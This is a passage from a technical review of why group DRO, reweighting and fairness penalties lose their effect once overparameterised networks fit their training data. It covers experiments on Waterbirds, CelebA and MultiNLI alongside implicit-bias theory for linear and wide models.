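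*A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2026) covers bounds over sets of models that change with the training data. It says Nagarajan and Kolter proved that every bound over a fixed set must be vacuous in deep learning, but their theorem covers only particular examples. Sets that depend on the data avoid the flipping argument, because the set for the flipped dataset need not contain the model trained on the original. A proof that uses such sets must then control how strongly they depend on the data.

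Whether uniform convergence can explain the behaviour of practical networks is still an open question. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, cite meaningful negative results and some positive signs. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) argues that we should not expect any single classical mechanism to explain every case of good generalisation.

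## What experiments show about the worst-off group

When a large network trains until it fits the training data, its generalisation gap is often small on average but very large for the smallest group. Group DRO and fairness penalties then do little to reduce that group's gap, because both act on training errors and the network no longer makes any.

### Perfect training accuracy in every group

Sagawa and colleagues established this experimentally by taking networks that had already learned from large general datasets and training them further on three tasks. They used ResNet-50 for two of the tasks, Waterbirds and CelebA. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the network had to tell blond from dark hair. The groups combine hair colour and gender, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men.

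The third task used BERT, a language model, on MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs. The model must classify the second sentence as following from the first, contradicting it, or doing neither. Contradictions often contain words such as "never" or "nobody", so a model can score well on average by using negation to predict contradiction. Combining the three labels with the presence or absence of negation gives six groups, the smallest of which has 1,521 of the 206,175 examples.

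The standard runs kept the usual settings and made 300 passes over the data for Waterbirds, 50 for CelebA and 20 for MultiNLI. Other runs used a much stronger L2 penalty, which discourages large weights, or stopped early, after one pass for the image datasets and three for the text dataset. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Task and training | ERM, training data | ERM, new data | Group DRO, training data | Group DRO, new data |
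|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 100.0 | 60.0 | 100.0 | 76.9 |
| CelebA, standard | 99.9 | 41.1 | 100.0 | 41.1 |
| MultiNLI, standard | 99.9 | 65.7 | 99.0 | 66.4 |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 35.7 | 21.3 | 97.5 | 84.6 |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 40.4 | 37.8 | 93.4 | 86.7 |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 7.1 | 6.7 | 74.2 | 86.0 |
| CelebA, early stopping | 14.2 | 25.0 | 85.1 | 88.3 |
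| MultiNLI, early stopping | 78.6 | 66.0 | 83.3 | 77.7 |

In the standard runs, both methods fitted at least 99 per cent of the training examples in every group. ERM's average accuracy on new data was also high, at 97.3, 94.8 and 82.5 per cent on the three tasks. But on CelebA, both the ERM and group DRO models misclassified most blond men in the new data.

Under standard training, group DRO did not improve worst-group accuracy on CelebA or MultiNLI, but it raised it by 17 points on Waterbirds, contrary to Sagawa and colleagues' conclusion that it brought no improvement. Each accuracy figure has a sampling error of only about 2 points, so the choice of test images can't explain the gain, though variation between training runs might explain part of it. A real effect would be consistent with the theory, because group weights influence training until the loss vanishes, so they can affect which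 perfect fit training reaches.

### Training error and generalisation gap

Under standard training, the ERM model for Waterbirds misclassified 40 per cent of the worst group in new data but none of it in the training data. The worst group's generalisation gap was therefore 40 points, compared with 2.7 points on average, and group DRO had almost no training risk left to reduce.

With the strong penalty, the networks could no longer fit all the training data. ERM had a training error of 64.3 per cent on the worst group, because a group of 56 images hardly affects the average loss. Group DRO kept that error at 2.5 per cent. Worst-group accuracy fell by similar amounts from training to new data, 14.4 points for ERM and 12.9 for group DRO. These figures only approximate the generalisation gaps, since the worst group in training may not be the worst group on new data.

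The penalty alone was harmful. It lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0 to 21.3 per cent, and early stopping lowered it to 6.7 per cent. On MultiNLI, stronger L2 penalties did not help either method, and only early stopping allowed group DRO to pull ahead. (In some early-stopping runs accuracy is higher on new data than in training, presumably because the training figure includes predictions from early in the pass.)

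Group DRO can still be useful when a model classifies every training image in a group correctly. In the penalised group DRO model for Waterbirds, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on new data than on training data for the smallest group, and 1.0 point lower for the largest. The smallest group's accuracy on new data was at least 84.6 per cent, so the model must have classified all 56 of that group's training images correctly. The penalty kept the losses on those images from vanishing, so the group weights could still affect training.

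Sagawa and colleagues also compared the methods after tuning the penalty and stopping time for each one. They included upweighting, which samples all groups equally often.

| Worst-group accuracy after tuning | ERM | Upweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

Upweighting with fixed weights achieves most of the gain over ERM on the image tasks. Group DRO's lead over upweighting there is at most about twice its sampling error, and group DRO had one more setting to tune, an adjustment for group size. The main evidence for group DRO over upweighting comes from MultiNLI, where it led by 13 points. Upweighting did worse than ERM on that task because it overemphasised the rare group, which hurt performance on the others.

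This tuning relied on group labels in the validation data, and for Waterbirds the validation set had equal numbers of each kind of bird on land and on water. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that tuning would be noisier on validation data as skewed as the training data. They also tested imperfect group labels on CelebA by replacing gender with whether the person wears lipstick and adding four irrelevant attributes, which produced 64 groups. Group DRO with a strong penalty still reached 78.9 per cent accuracy in the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7 per cent with the correct groups and 37.8 per cent for ERM.

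### Fairness penalties on networks that fit the data

Many fairness methods aim for equal error rates instead of a low worst-group risk. A common criterion is equalised odds, which requires the false-positive rate and the false-negative rate to be the same in every group. A developer can add the difference to the training objective as a penalty, for example

$$\min_\theta\ \hat R(\theta)+\lambda\,\big|\widehat{\mathrm{FNR}}_A(\theta)-\widehat{\mathrm{FNR}}_B(\theta)\big|,$$

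where $\hat R$ is the average training loss, $\widehat{\mathrm{FNR}}$ is a group's false-negative rate on the training data and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A model with no training errors has false-negative and false-positive rates of zero in both groups, so it meets equalised odds on the training set automatically, and the penalty is zero for any $\lambda$.

The argument does not extend to demographic parity, which requires the same share of positive predictions in each group. If 20 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women in the training data have a positive label, a model that fits the data perfectly reproduces that difference, so a penalty on the difference remains nonzero.

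Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime*, tested MinDiff, a penalty from Google's TensorFlow responsible-AI toolkit. It penalises differences between a model's outputs for two groups on examples with a positive label. They trained networks of different widths to recognise blond hair in CelebA and measured how much more often the networks missed it in men than in women. Networks wider than about 11 channels could fit all the training data.

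The strongest penalty reduced the gap in false-negative rates on new data from 48.8 to 37.1 percentage points at width 5, but only from 44.8 to 42.4 at width 9 and from 42.5 to 41.6 at width 64. The estimate of 37.1 has a margin of about 6 points either way, but the benefit had clearly almost disappeared in the networks that could fit the data. In an overparameterised network, the training loss and the training gap both reached zero after about 20,000 of 48,000 steps, and optimisation stopped.

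Veldanda and colleagues then combined MinDiff with other regularisation methods. They adjusted each group's decision threshold until the gap was at most 10 points, then compared test errors. The widest network had an error of 5.8 per cent without MinDiff, 6.1 per cent with it, and 4.7 per cent with MinDiff and early stopping. These figures do not include early stopping without MinDiff, so they do not show how much of the improvement came from the fairness penalty.

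Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, make the stronger claim that fairness penalties can make a network less fair than it would be without them. Their main evidence comes from CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays labelled for five conditions. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that the model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. The table shows the difference in AUC between men and women, averaged over the five conditions.

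| Objective | Training data | Validation data | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.047 |
| Equalised-odds penalty | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.087 |
| Penalty for unequal positive predictions | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.076 |
| Equal-loss penalty | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.028 |
| Loss of the worse-off sex | 0.052 | 0.008 | 0.049 |

The equalised-odds penalty nearly doubled the gap on the test data, but the test set has only 234 images. On the validation set, which has about 45,000 images and which this version of the penalty did not use, the gap was 0.007 with and without the penalty. The evidence that the penalty had no effect is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it did harm. The networks were also not quite interpolating, with an average training AUC of about 0.95.

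The equal-loss penalty appears to have worked, but the gaps between age groups widened for consolidation, the condition where the gap between the sexes narrowed most. Cherepanova and colleagues also applied the penalties to held-out images, where the network could not start from a perfect fit. The AUC gap did not shrink even on those images, so part of the problem was that equal losses or equal error rates are a poor substitute for equal AUC.

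Face-recognition experiments show that fairness can fail to generalise even when a model does not fit its training data perfectly. Standard training of a ResNet-18 gave an accuracy gap between men and women of 3.0 points in training and 4.6 points on new people. Minimising the loss of the worse-off sex closed the training gap, but only by lowering training accuracy to 78.0 per cent for both sexes, and the gap on new people was still 4.2 points. Training a larger network to separate the faces of different women more widely reduced the gap from 6.3 to 1.4 points on new photographs of people in the training set, but increased it from 4.2 to 8.1 points on people outside the training set.

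A network can also overfit a fairness penalty when only a few examples have group labels. *FRAPPE* (2023) reports an experiment that applied the MinDiff penalty to Adult, a census dataset for predicting income. The prediction loss used all the training data, but the penalty used only 0.1 per cent of it, which is a few dozen people. The gap in false-positive rates between groups soon vanished on those people but kept growing on the test set. When group labels were plentiful, the gap was low on both the training and test data. The amount of data with group labels can therefore matter more than the size of the whole dataset.

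A fairness penalty that does not depend on errors need not vanish when the model fits its training data perfectly. In *On Demographic Group Fairness Guarantees in Deep Learning*, Luo, Wen and colleagues (2024) penalise differences between groups in the mean and covariance of the network's internal features, which can differ even when every prediction is correct. They report better overall and subgroup results on six datasets, including CheXpert. Even when this penalty is nonzero, it only equalises features on the training data, so the face-recognition results are a reason to test it on new people.

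### Comparisons from 2026

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared correction methods on much smaller datasets. They trained ResNet-18 networks from random starting weights on five image tasks, four of them in two versions, for a total of nine settings. Eight settings had 800 training images each, with only 8 in each minority group. The ninth used about 1,200 microscope images of ovarian follicles.

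Before any correction, the network had 100 per cent training accuracy in every group in seven of the nine settings, but its worst-group accuracy on new data in those settings was between 1.0 and 42.1 per cent. The 2019 result thus also appears in a different architecture without pre-training, and on medical images as well as photographs.

Delzer and Bender then applied five methods to the same trained networks:

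- Group DRO continued training with a strong weight penalty.
- Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrained only the last layer on a balanced subset.
- P-ClArC removed the internal direction that encodes the misleading feature, such as a watermark.
- RR-ClArC penalised the network's sensitivity to that direction.
- Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) generated altered images that changed the network's prediction, had a teacher label them, and added those that the network got wrong to the training data.

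The next table averages their worst-group accuracies over the nine settings, with correct group labels for the methods that need them.

| Method | Mean worst-group accuracy | Settings where it was best |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 22 | 0 |
| DFR | 36 | 1 |
| P-ClArC | 48 | 0 |
| Group DRO | 48 | 1 |
| RR-ClArC | 61 | 3 |
| CFKD | 63 | 4 |

Group DRO more than doubled the mean but was rarely the best method. In one setting, where the misleading feature was a watermark on photographs of smiling and unsmiling people, it lowered worst-group accuracy from 7.3 to 4.8 per cent. CFKD led, but it had an advantage that the other methods lacked, because its teacher, which stood in for a human expert, was a network trained on a balanced version of the data. The ranking therefore partly reflects how much information each method received.

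In most settings, DFR retrained the last layer on a balanced subset of 32 images, all from the original training set. The network usually classified these images perfectly already, so the loss was negligible and retraining hardly changed the layer. On the follicle images, the network started with 81.6 per cent accuracy on the subset, and DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 48.1 to 70.8 per cent, the best result of any method on those images. The original proposal for DFR recommends retraining on held-out images, which would probably have helped in the other settings too.

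Tuning was the other major difficulty. In the eight artificial settings, each minority group had two validation images, so its validation accuracy could only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent. Delzer and Bender call model selection under these conditions unreliable, and the results with inferred group labels support this. They inferred the labels by clustering maps of the image regions that influenced each prediction, which gave usable labels in only five of the nine settings. On one set of tissue images, group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 75.6 per cent with correct labels to 38.6 per cent with inferred ones. In the watermark setting it rose from 4.8 to 40.8 per cent, although only 20 per cent of the labels in one inferred minority group were correct. This improvement with less accurate labels suggests that model selection depended largely on chance.

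*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) provides a common framework for 19 methods for text classification, including ERM and group DRO. It covers classifiers trained on several sources, such as clinical notes from different hospitals, when the link between source and label changes after training. The source of each text is known during training and validation but not when the classifier is used. The researchers find that ERM is vulnerable to this change, and that removing the correlation between source and label from the training data remains a strong baseline. More elaborate training objectives therefore need to outperform a simple change to the data, much as group DRO needs to outperform upweighting on the image tasks.

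### Which current training is affected

Whether group weights lose their effect depends on the length of training as well as the size of the model. BERT has about 110 million parameters, hundreds of times the number of MultiNLI training examples. It had fitted almost all the training data after 20 passes, but not after three. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was less than one point higher than ERM's after 20 passes and 12 points higher after three. Sagawa and colleagues note that developers commonly train image models to convergence but fine-tune language models for only a few passes, because average accuracy soon levels off. Fine-tuning can still fit the data perfectly when the labelled dataset is small and training repeats it many times.

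Pre-training a language model in a single pass over its data is different because each batch is new, so the training loss is a fair estimate of the loss on new text from the same sources. The loss also can't fall to zero, because most texts could continue in more than one way. If two next words are equally likely, no model can get its expected loss on that word below $\ln 2\approx0.69$. Sagawa and colleagues similarly note that trade-offs between the groups' losses arise naturally in earlier work that applied group DRO to language modelling. The difference shrinks if developers repeat a scarce source, such as text in a rare language, many times.

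The language-model uses of group DRO mentioned earlier differ in whether the model fits its training data perfectly. In pre-training, where Cao and colleagues tried their group-weight update, the losses normally stay well above zero. In reinforcement learning with prompts grouped by difficulty, the weights can also still affect training, as long as the model fails on some of the hard prompts. Post-training on a fixed set of examples from several sources may or may not reach a perfect fit, depending on the number of passes. Using regret instead of risk would not help after a perfect fit, because if every source's loss is zero, every regret is zero too.

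Developers can check this by recording each group's training loss. The average loss is less sensitive, because a small group's loss can be much higher. In Waterbirds, an average training loss of 0.001 would still allow a loss of about 0.086 on the 56 waterbirds on land.

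## Implicit regularisation: which perfect fit training selects

When many models fit the training data perfectly, the training algorithm determines which one is selected. For linear models, gradient descent approaches the perfect fit with the smallest parameters or the largest margin, and the group weights do not affect the result. This helps with the generalisation guarantee, because the bound has to cover only one kind of model. But because the selection ignores groups, it can produce a model that relies on the majority's pattern and memorises the exceptions.

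### The smallest perfect fit

Consider a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than examples. If example $j$ carries the weight $q_{t,j}$ in step $t$, gradient descent makes the update

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\sum_{j=1}^n q_{t,j}\,(\theta_t\cdot x_j-y_j)\,x_j .$$

Every step adds a combination of the training inputs, and the weights and errors determine how much of each input it adds. If training starts at $\theta=0$, the parameters are therefore always a combination of those inputs.

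Suppose the inputs are linearly independent, so that none of them is a combination of the others. Then exactly one combination fits all the labels, because its $n$ coefficients must satisfy $n$ independent equations. Any other perfect fit equals this one plus a vector at right angles to every training input, and by Pythagoras's theorem that addition makes it longer. If the training loss goes to zero, the parameters therefore approach the perfect fit with the smallest norm,

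$$\hat\theta=X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}y,$$

where the rows of $X$ are the training inputs and $y$ lists the labels.

In the earlier two-person example, every model $(1,-2,c)$ fits the data. Training from zero gives $c=0$, so the prediction for the input $(1,1,1)$ is $-1$. If the third parameter starts at 5 instead, it stays at 5 because the third coordinate is zero in both training inputs. The prediction is then 4. The starting point therefore determines which of these perfect fits training selects.

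### The largest margin

With logistic loss, which is $\ln(1+e^{-y\,\theta\cdot x})$ for a label $y=\pm1$, the parameters keep growing if a linear model can classify every training example correctly. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out the direction in which the parameters grow. For any dataset that a linear model can classify perfectly, any starting point and a small enough step size, they prove that

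$$\theta_t=\hat\theta\,\ln t+\rho_t,\qquad \hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta\|\theta\|^2\ \text{ subject to }\ y_j\,\theta\cdot x_j\ge1\ \text{ for all } j,$$

where the remainder $\rho_t$ grows at most like $\ln\ln t$ and is bounded for almost all datasets. The vector $\hat\theta$ points in the maximum-margin direction. Among all classifiers with parameters of length 1, the one in this direction has the largest value of $y_j\,\theta\cdot x_j$ on its worst training example.

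This happens because the loss has an exponential tail. An example with a margin of 20 contributes about 22,000 times less to the gradient than an example with a margin of 10. As the parameters grow, the gradient comes almost entirely from the examples with the smallest margins, called support vectors. The parameters then point in the direction of a non-negative combination of support vectors, which characterises the maximum-margin solution.

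Gradient descent converges to the maximum-margin direction very slowly. After $t$ steps, the distance to that direction shrinks as $1/\ln t$ for almost all datasets, while the loss shrinks as $1/t$. Going from a thousand steps to a million lowers the loss by a factor of about 1,000 but only halves the distance. The result is also specific to gradient descent. Soudry and colleagues point out that adaptive methods such as Adam, a common choice for training neural networks, have a different implicit bias.

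### Why the group weights drop out

The argument for squared loss allowed the weights $q_{t,j}$ to change at every step. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) turn this into a general result in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*. They consider every method that repeatedly takes gradient steps on a weighted sum of the example losses, which includes ERM, importance weighting and group DRO. Importance weighting fixes the weights in advance, usually so that all groups count equally, while group DRO changes them during training.

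For a linear model with squared loss and linearly independent inputs, Zhai and colleagues prove that any two reweighting methods reach the same model if they start at the same point and both drive the training loss to zero. The weights affect the path training takes, but every update is a linear combination of the training inputs, and only one perfect fit can be reached from a given starting point by adding such combinations.

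A second theorem shows that the loss reaches zero if the learning rate is small and each example's weight settles at a positive value. Group DRO can meet this condition with its multiplicative updates. If the losses shrink geometrically, the sum of all future losses is finite, so the weights settle at positive values. This is not a full proof for group DRO, because the theorem assumes that the weights settle.

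Zhai and colleagues tested the result on six MNIST images, five of the digit 0 and one of the digit 1, using a linear model with 784 parameters. ERM, importance weighting and group DRO all reached a training loss of zero, and the differences between their parameter vectors vanished. The group weights in group DRO settled at positive values, as the theorem requires. The experiment illustrates the theorem, but with only six images it provides little evidence about practical networks.

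Reweighting is only guaranteed to leave the final model unchanged if every weight is positive. Giving an example zero weight removes it, and the trained model is then a combination of fewer inputs. Subsampling, which discards majority examples until all groups have the same size, can therefore change the final model, even though reweighting the full dataset to the same proportions can't.

Zhai and colleagues prove that a linear model trained with logistic loss converges in direction to the maximum-margin solution, whatever positive values the example weights settle at, if the inputs are linearly independent and the learning rate is small. Kini, Paraskevas and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, find the same for class weights when minimising the loss under a growing limit on the parameter norm.

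The weights lose their effect slowly, as a small calculation shows. Suppose two examples have inputs of length 1 at right angles, and one has 21 times the weight of the other, which is roughly the factor by which equal group weights raise the weight of a waterbird on land. With very small steps and exponential loss, which is close to logistic loss at large margins, the heavier example has margin $\ln(1+21t)$ after training time $t$, and the lighter one has margin $\ln(1+t)$.

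| Training time | Margin, heavy example | Margin, light example | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.7 | 4.6 | 1.66 |
| 1 million | 16.9 | 13.8 | 1.22 |
| 1 trillion | 30.7 | 27.6 | 1.11 |

The difference between the margins stays near $\ln 21\approx3$ while both margins grow, so their ratio tends to 1. After a realistic number of training steps, the weights can still have a visible effect, even if every training prediction has long been correct. This may partly explain why group DRO gained 17 points on Waterbirds in the 2019 experiments, although that network was not linear.

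### Very wide networks

A neural network behaves like a linear model as long as its parameters stay close to their starting values $\theta_0$. Its prediction is then approximately

$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+(\theta-\theta_0)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0),$$

which is linear in $\theta$, with the gradient taking the place of the input. In a very wide network each parameter has to move only a little to fit the data, so the approximation can hold throughout training.

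For squared loss, Zhai and colleagues prove that a wide network trained with any of these reweighting methods makes nearly the same predictions as the same network trained with ERM. On any new input of length at most 1, the two networks' predictions differ by at most order $m^{-1/4}$, where $m$ is the width of the hidden layers. Halving this bound requires a network 16 times as wide, though they note that a sharper proof would reduce the required increase in width to little more than a factor of four.

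The theorem requires a fully connected network with a differentiable activation function, which excludes ReLU. The weights on the training examples must converge to positive values, and the gradients at the training inputs must be linearly independent. The output layer must be initialised to zero. Zhai and colleagues added this condition because they found a flaw in an earlier proof that wide networks stay close to their linear approximations.

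The same proof can't work for logistic loss without a penalty. The parameters have to grow without limit to drive the loss towards zero, so they eventually move far from $\theta_0$. The network's gradient then changes, and the gap between the network and its linear approximation grows without bound. A linear model doesn't have this problem, because the gradient of its prediction is always the input.

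This leaves a large gap between the theorems and practice. Most image and text classifiers use cross-entropy, the general form of logistic loss, and many learn features very different from those they start with. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that they assume linear or very wide models and long training without early stopping. Their paper's title is therefore stronger than their theorems. They cite evidence that reweighting methods often fail to beat ERM in real applications even with early stopping, but those failures must have another explanation, because the theorems describe only the end of training.

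### From a selected model to a guarantee

Knowing where training ends replaces the whole class of models with a much smaller one. For squared loss, Koehler and colleagues' bound for perfect fits with small norm then applies, if the data meet its conditions. For classification there are margin bounds. Suppose all inputs have length at most $B$, and the trained linear classifier, scaled to length 1, has a margin of at least $\gamma$ on every training example. For a $\gamma$ chosen in advance, its error rate in group $i$ is, with high probability, at most

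$$\frac{2B}{\gamma\sqrt{n_i}}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n_i}} .$$

The bound does not depend on the number of parameters. With $B=1$ and $\gamma=0.1$, its first term is 0.2 for a group of 10,000 and 2.7 for a group of 56, so the bound is useful only for the large group. The small group would need a margin about 13 times as large to get the same first term. The maximum-margin solution maximises the smallest margin over the whole training set without adjusting for group size, so one unusual example in any group can limit the margin that the bound uses for every group.

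### When memorising costs less than learning

The preference for small norms can also make training favour the wrong feature. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) analyses a model that can use two features. The core feature indicates the correct label in every group but is noisy. The misleading feature is much less noisy but indicates the wrong label in the minority groups. Each input also has many coordinates of pure noise, which a model can use to memorise individual examples.

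In the following setup, 20 of the 1,000 training examples are exceptions. The core feature is the label plus Gaussian noise of variance 1. The misleading feature equals the label for the 980 ordinary examples and the negative of the label for the exceptions. Each input also has a noise part of length 1, which is orthogonal to the noise part of every other input. We compare models by their squared norm and require a margin of at least 1 on every training example.

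A parameter of 1 on the misleading feature gives the ordinary examples a margin of 1 and contributes 1 to the squared norm. The exceptions have a margin of $-1$, so each needs 2 more. Adding twice an example's own noise vector, multiplied by its label, provides this and adds 4 to the squared norm. With 20 exceptions, the total is $1+20\times4=81$. A model that uses only the core feature has to add noise vectors for every example whose core feature is too noisy, in every group. Even with the best parameter, about 0.67, its squared norm is about 460.

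The model with the lowest total penalty, about 67, uses both features, with parameters of about 0.95 on the misleading one and 0.3 on the core one. It fits all 20 exceptions in the training data but misclassifies about 98 per cent of new ones, much like the model for the misled group in the earlier example.

Sagawa and colleagues prove the general pattern. A model can use the misleading feature at a cost that grows with the number of exceptions, while the cost of relying on the core feature alone grows with the size of the whole dataset. Their main theorem shows that the maximum-margin classifier then has an error of at least two thirds in the worst group, with high probability, if there are enough noise coordinates. Its conditions are strict:

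- At most one training example in 2,001 is an exception, and there are at least 100 exceptions.
- The core feature has noise of variance at least 1.
- The misleading feature has noise of variance at most $1/(16\ln(100\,n_{\text{maj}}))$, where $n_{\text{maj}}$ is the number of ordinary examples.
- The squared length of the noise part is at most about $n_{\text{maj}}/360{,}000$.

A reweighted model without noise coordinates has a worst-group error below one quarter in a matching case with unlimited data and a noiseless misleading feature. Group weights do not affect a linear model's maximum-margin direction, so the bad result applies to both ERM and reweighted training.

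A norm-based bound would at least signal the problem here. If the squared norm grows in proportion to the number of exceptions, $n_{\min}$, the bound for a group of size $n_i$ is of order $\sqrt{n_{\min}/n_i}$. This is small for a much larger majority, but for the exceptions it stays of order 1, even if the developer collects more data at the same group proportions.

### Model size and the worst-off group

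Sagawa and colleagues also varied the size of real models. For CelebA, they trained a ResNet-10, a small image network, at widths from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they used logistic regression on up to 10,000 random features computed from the output of a fixed, pre-trained ResNet-18. They also created an artificial dataset of 3,000 examples, 10 per cent of them exceptions. The table gives the worst group's error rate on new data, in per cent.

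| Dataset | Reweighted, best small model | Reweighted, overparameterised | ERM, any size |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6 | over 60 | over 50 |
| Waterbirds | 26.6 | 42.4 at best | about 44 |
| Artificial data | 28.5 | about 55 | over 48 |

Larger models had lower average errors on all three datasets. But under reweighting, the model with the lowest worst-group error was always too small to fit the training data. On Waterbirds, that model had 90 random features and misclassified 17.7 per cent of its worst training group.

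In the large models, reweighting performed about as poorly as ERM, which did badly on the smallest groups at every size and so had little performance to lose. Much of the harm from greater size in these experiments therefore comes from losing the benefit of the group weights. The Waterbirds experiment matches the theory closely because the model is linear in its trained parameters and uses logistic loss without a penalty.

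ERM can neglect small groups even without overparameterisation. *When majority rules, minority loses* (2025) bounds the distance between the jointly trained linear model and the best model for the majority alone. If the two groups' inputs vary equally in every direction, this distance is at most $(2n_{\min}/n_{\text{maj}})(1 + d)$, where $d$ is the distance between the groups' own best models. With 56 minority examples and 4,739 majority examples, $2n_{\min}/n_{\text{maj}}$ is about 0.024. The result requires a unique best model for each group, so it does not apply when there are more parameters than examples.

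In the artificial data, increasing model size was harmful only when the exceptions were rare enough and the misleading feature was at least as informative as the core feature. Replacing the misleading feature with noise removed the harm, and the best model for the worst group was then overparameterised. Balancing the groups had the same effect. The harm appeared when 10 per cent of the examples were exceptions, which is far outside the conditions of the theorem.

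Subsampling also reversed the trend, which is consistent with the argument about zero weights. On CelebA, an overparameterised network trained on a balanced subsample containing 3.4 per cent of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1 per cent and an average error of 11.1 per cent. The best small reweighted network, trained on all the data, had a similar average error of 11.3 per cent but a worst-group error of 25.6 per cent.

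Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, reached a more favourable conclusion about large models. They trained image networks of several types and BERT models with ERM until they fitted almost all the training data. Larger pre-trained models did better on the worst group in Waterbirds and MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, replacing a pre-trained ResNet-18 with a ResNet-152 reduced the worst-group error by about 18 per cent. On two CelebA tasks size made little difference, and models trained from random starting values neither improved nor got worse with size.

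The two studies are compatible, because Pham and colleagues used ERM while the harm in the 2020 study appeared under reweighting. Pre-training also makes it hard to isolate the effect of the parameter count, because a larger pre-trained network starts with different, and often better, features. Under the theory, the final model depends on the starting point and the features, even if it does not depend on the group weights. The flat results for randomly initialised networks suggest that extra parameters alone did not help the worst group.

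Pham and colleagues still recommend group DRO when group labels are available. Their ERM models had worst-group accuracies of 39.5, 58.4 and 67.5 per cent on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, 10 to 45 points below the group DRO figures they cite from the 2019 study. But the group DRO runs used a strong penalty or early stopping, so their results do not show that group weights help after a perfect fit.

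There is some direct evidence of memorisation inside trained networks. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports that interfering with certain critical neurons substantially reduced accuracy on minority groups but hardly affected the majority. This fits the idea that networks store the exceptions separately, although they may not do so through the norm-minimising mechanism of the linear model.

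### When extra parameters help a small group

Regression theory gives more exact conditions. Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, study two groups whose inputs have the same distribution but whose labels follow different linear rules. Let $s$ be the squared length of the minority's coefficients, $r$ the squared distance between the two groups' coefficients, $\tau^2$ the label noise and $\pi$ the majority's share. For the smallest-norm linear fit with $\kappa=d/n>1$ parameters per example, and independent input coordinates of variance 1, the minority's error above the noise approaches

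$$s\Big(1-\frac1\kappa\Big)+\frac{\tau^2}{\kappa-1}+r\Big(\frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{\kappa-1}+\frac{\pi^2}{\kappa}\Big)$$

as $n$ and $d$ grow together. (Their appendix states the part with $r$ differently and adds a cross term. That term is zero, because the missing signal is at right angles to everything the model has learned.) The first term is the signal that the model misses in directions outside the training inputs. It increases with $\kappa$, while the terms for noise and for the majority's influence decrease.

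For large $\kappa$, extra parameters reduce the minority's error exactly when noise and the majority's influence together exceed the minority's own signal, $\tau^2+\pi r>s$. The next table uses $s=1$, $\tau^2=0.1$ and a majority of 80 per cent. In the row for opposite rules, the majority's coefficients are the negative of the minority's, so $r=4$.

| Groups | $\kappa=2$ | $\kappa=5$ | $\kappa=20$ |
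|---|---|---|---|
| Same rule | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Opposite rules | 2.52 | 1.50 | 1.12 |

Both rows approach 1, the error of a model that always predicts zero. When the groups have opposite rules, the large model lowers the minority's error by learning less from the majority, but it still does no better than always predicting zero.

Subsampling reduces the majority's share to one half and raises $\kappa$, because less data remains. Starting from $\kappa=2$, it lowers the minority's error from 2.52 to 1.28 when the rules are opposite. When the rules are the same, it raises the minority's error from 0.60 to 0.83, because the discarded examples were useful to the minority too.

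In this linear model, adding parameters also means adding input dimensions. Maity and colleagues therefore turn to random features, which allow the model to grow while the inputs stay the same. They derive an exact limit for inputs spread uniformly over a sphere, and plot it for various majority shares and angles between the groups' coefficients. In every case plotted, the minority's error fell or stayed level as the model grew within the overparameterised range. This is a reading of the plots, not a proof for all parameter values. In their classification simulations, by contrast, extra parameters helped the minority when the angle was acute and hurt it when the angle was obtuse.

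*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) studies misleading features rather than conflicting rules. The label depends only on $d$ core features, but $d$ other features are correlated with them. Linear regression with no penalty and more examples than its $2d$ parameters does not, on average, rely on the misleading features. Adding a ridge penalty $\lambda\|\theta\|^2$ makes the model rely on them, because spreading a prediction over correlated features lowers the squared norm.

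Suppose there is one core feature and one misleading feature, both with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and the label equals the core feature. With unlimited data and $\lambda=0.05$, the parameters move from $(1,0)$ to about $(0.82,0.15)$. If both features are 1, the prediction is 0.97, close to the correct value of 1. If the misleading feature is $-1$ instead, the prediction drops to 0.67.

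An overparameterised random-features model behaves as if it had such a penalty even when $\lambda=0$. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, on new inputs, its predictions approach those of ridge regression on the original features with the penalty

$$\tilde\lambda=\frac{2d}{n}\,\frac{\tilde\mu^2}{\mu_1^2}+\frac{2d}{\mu_1^2\,p}\,\lambda .$$

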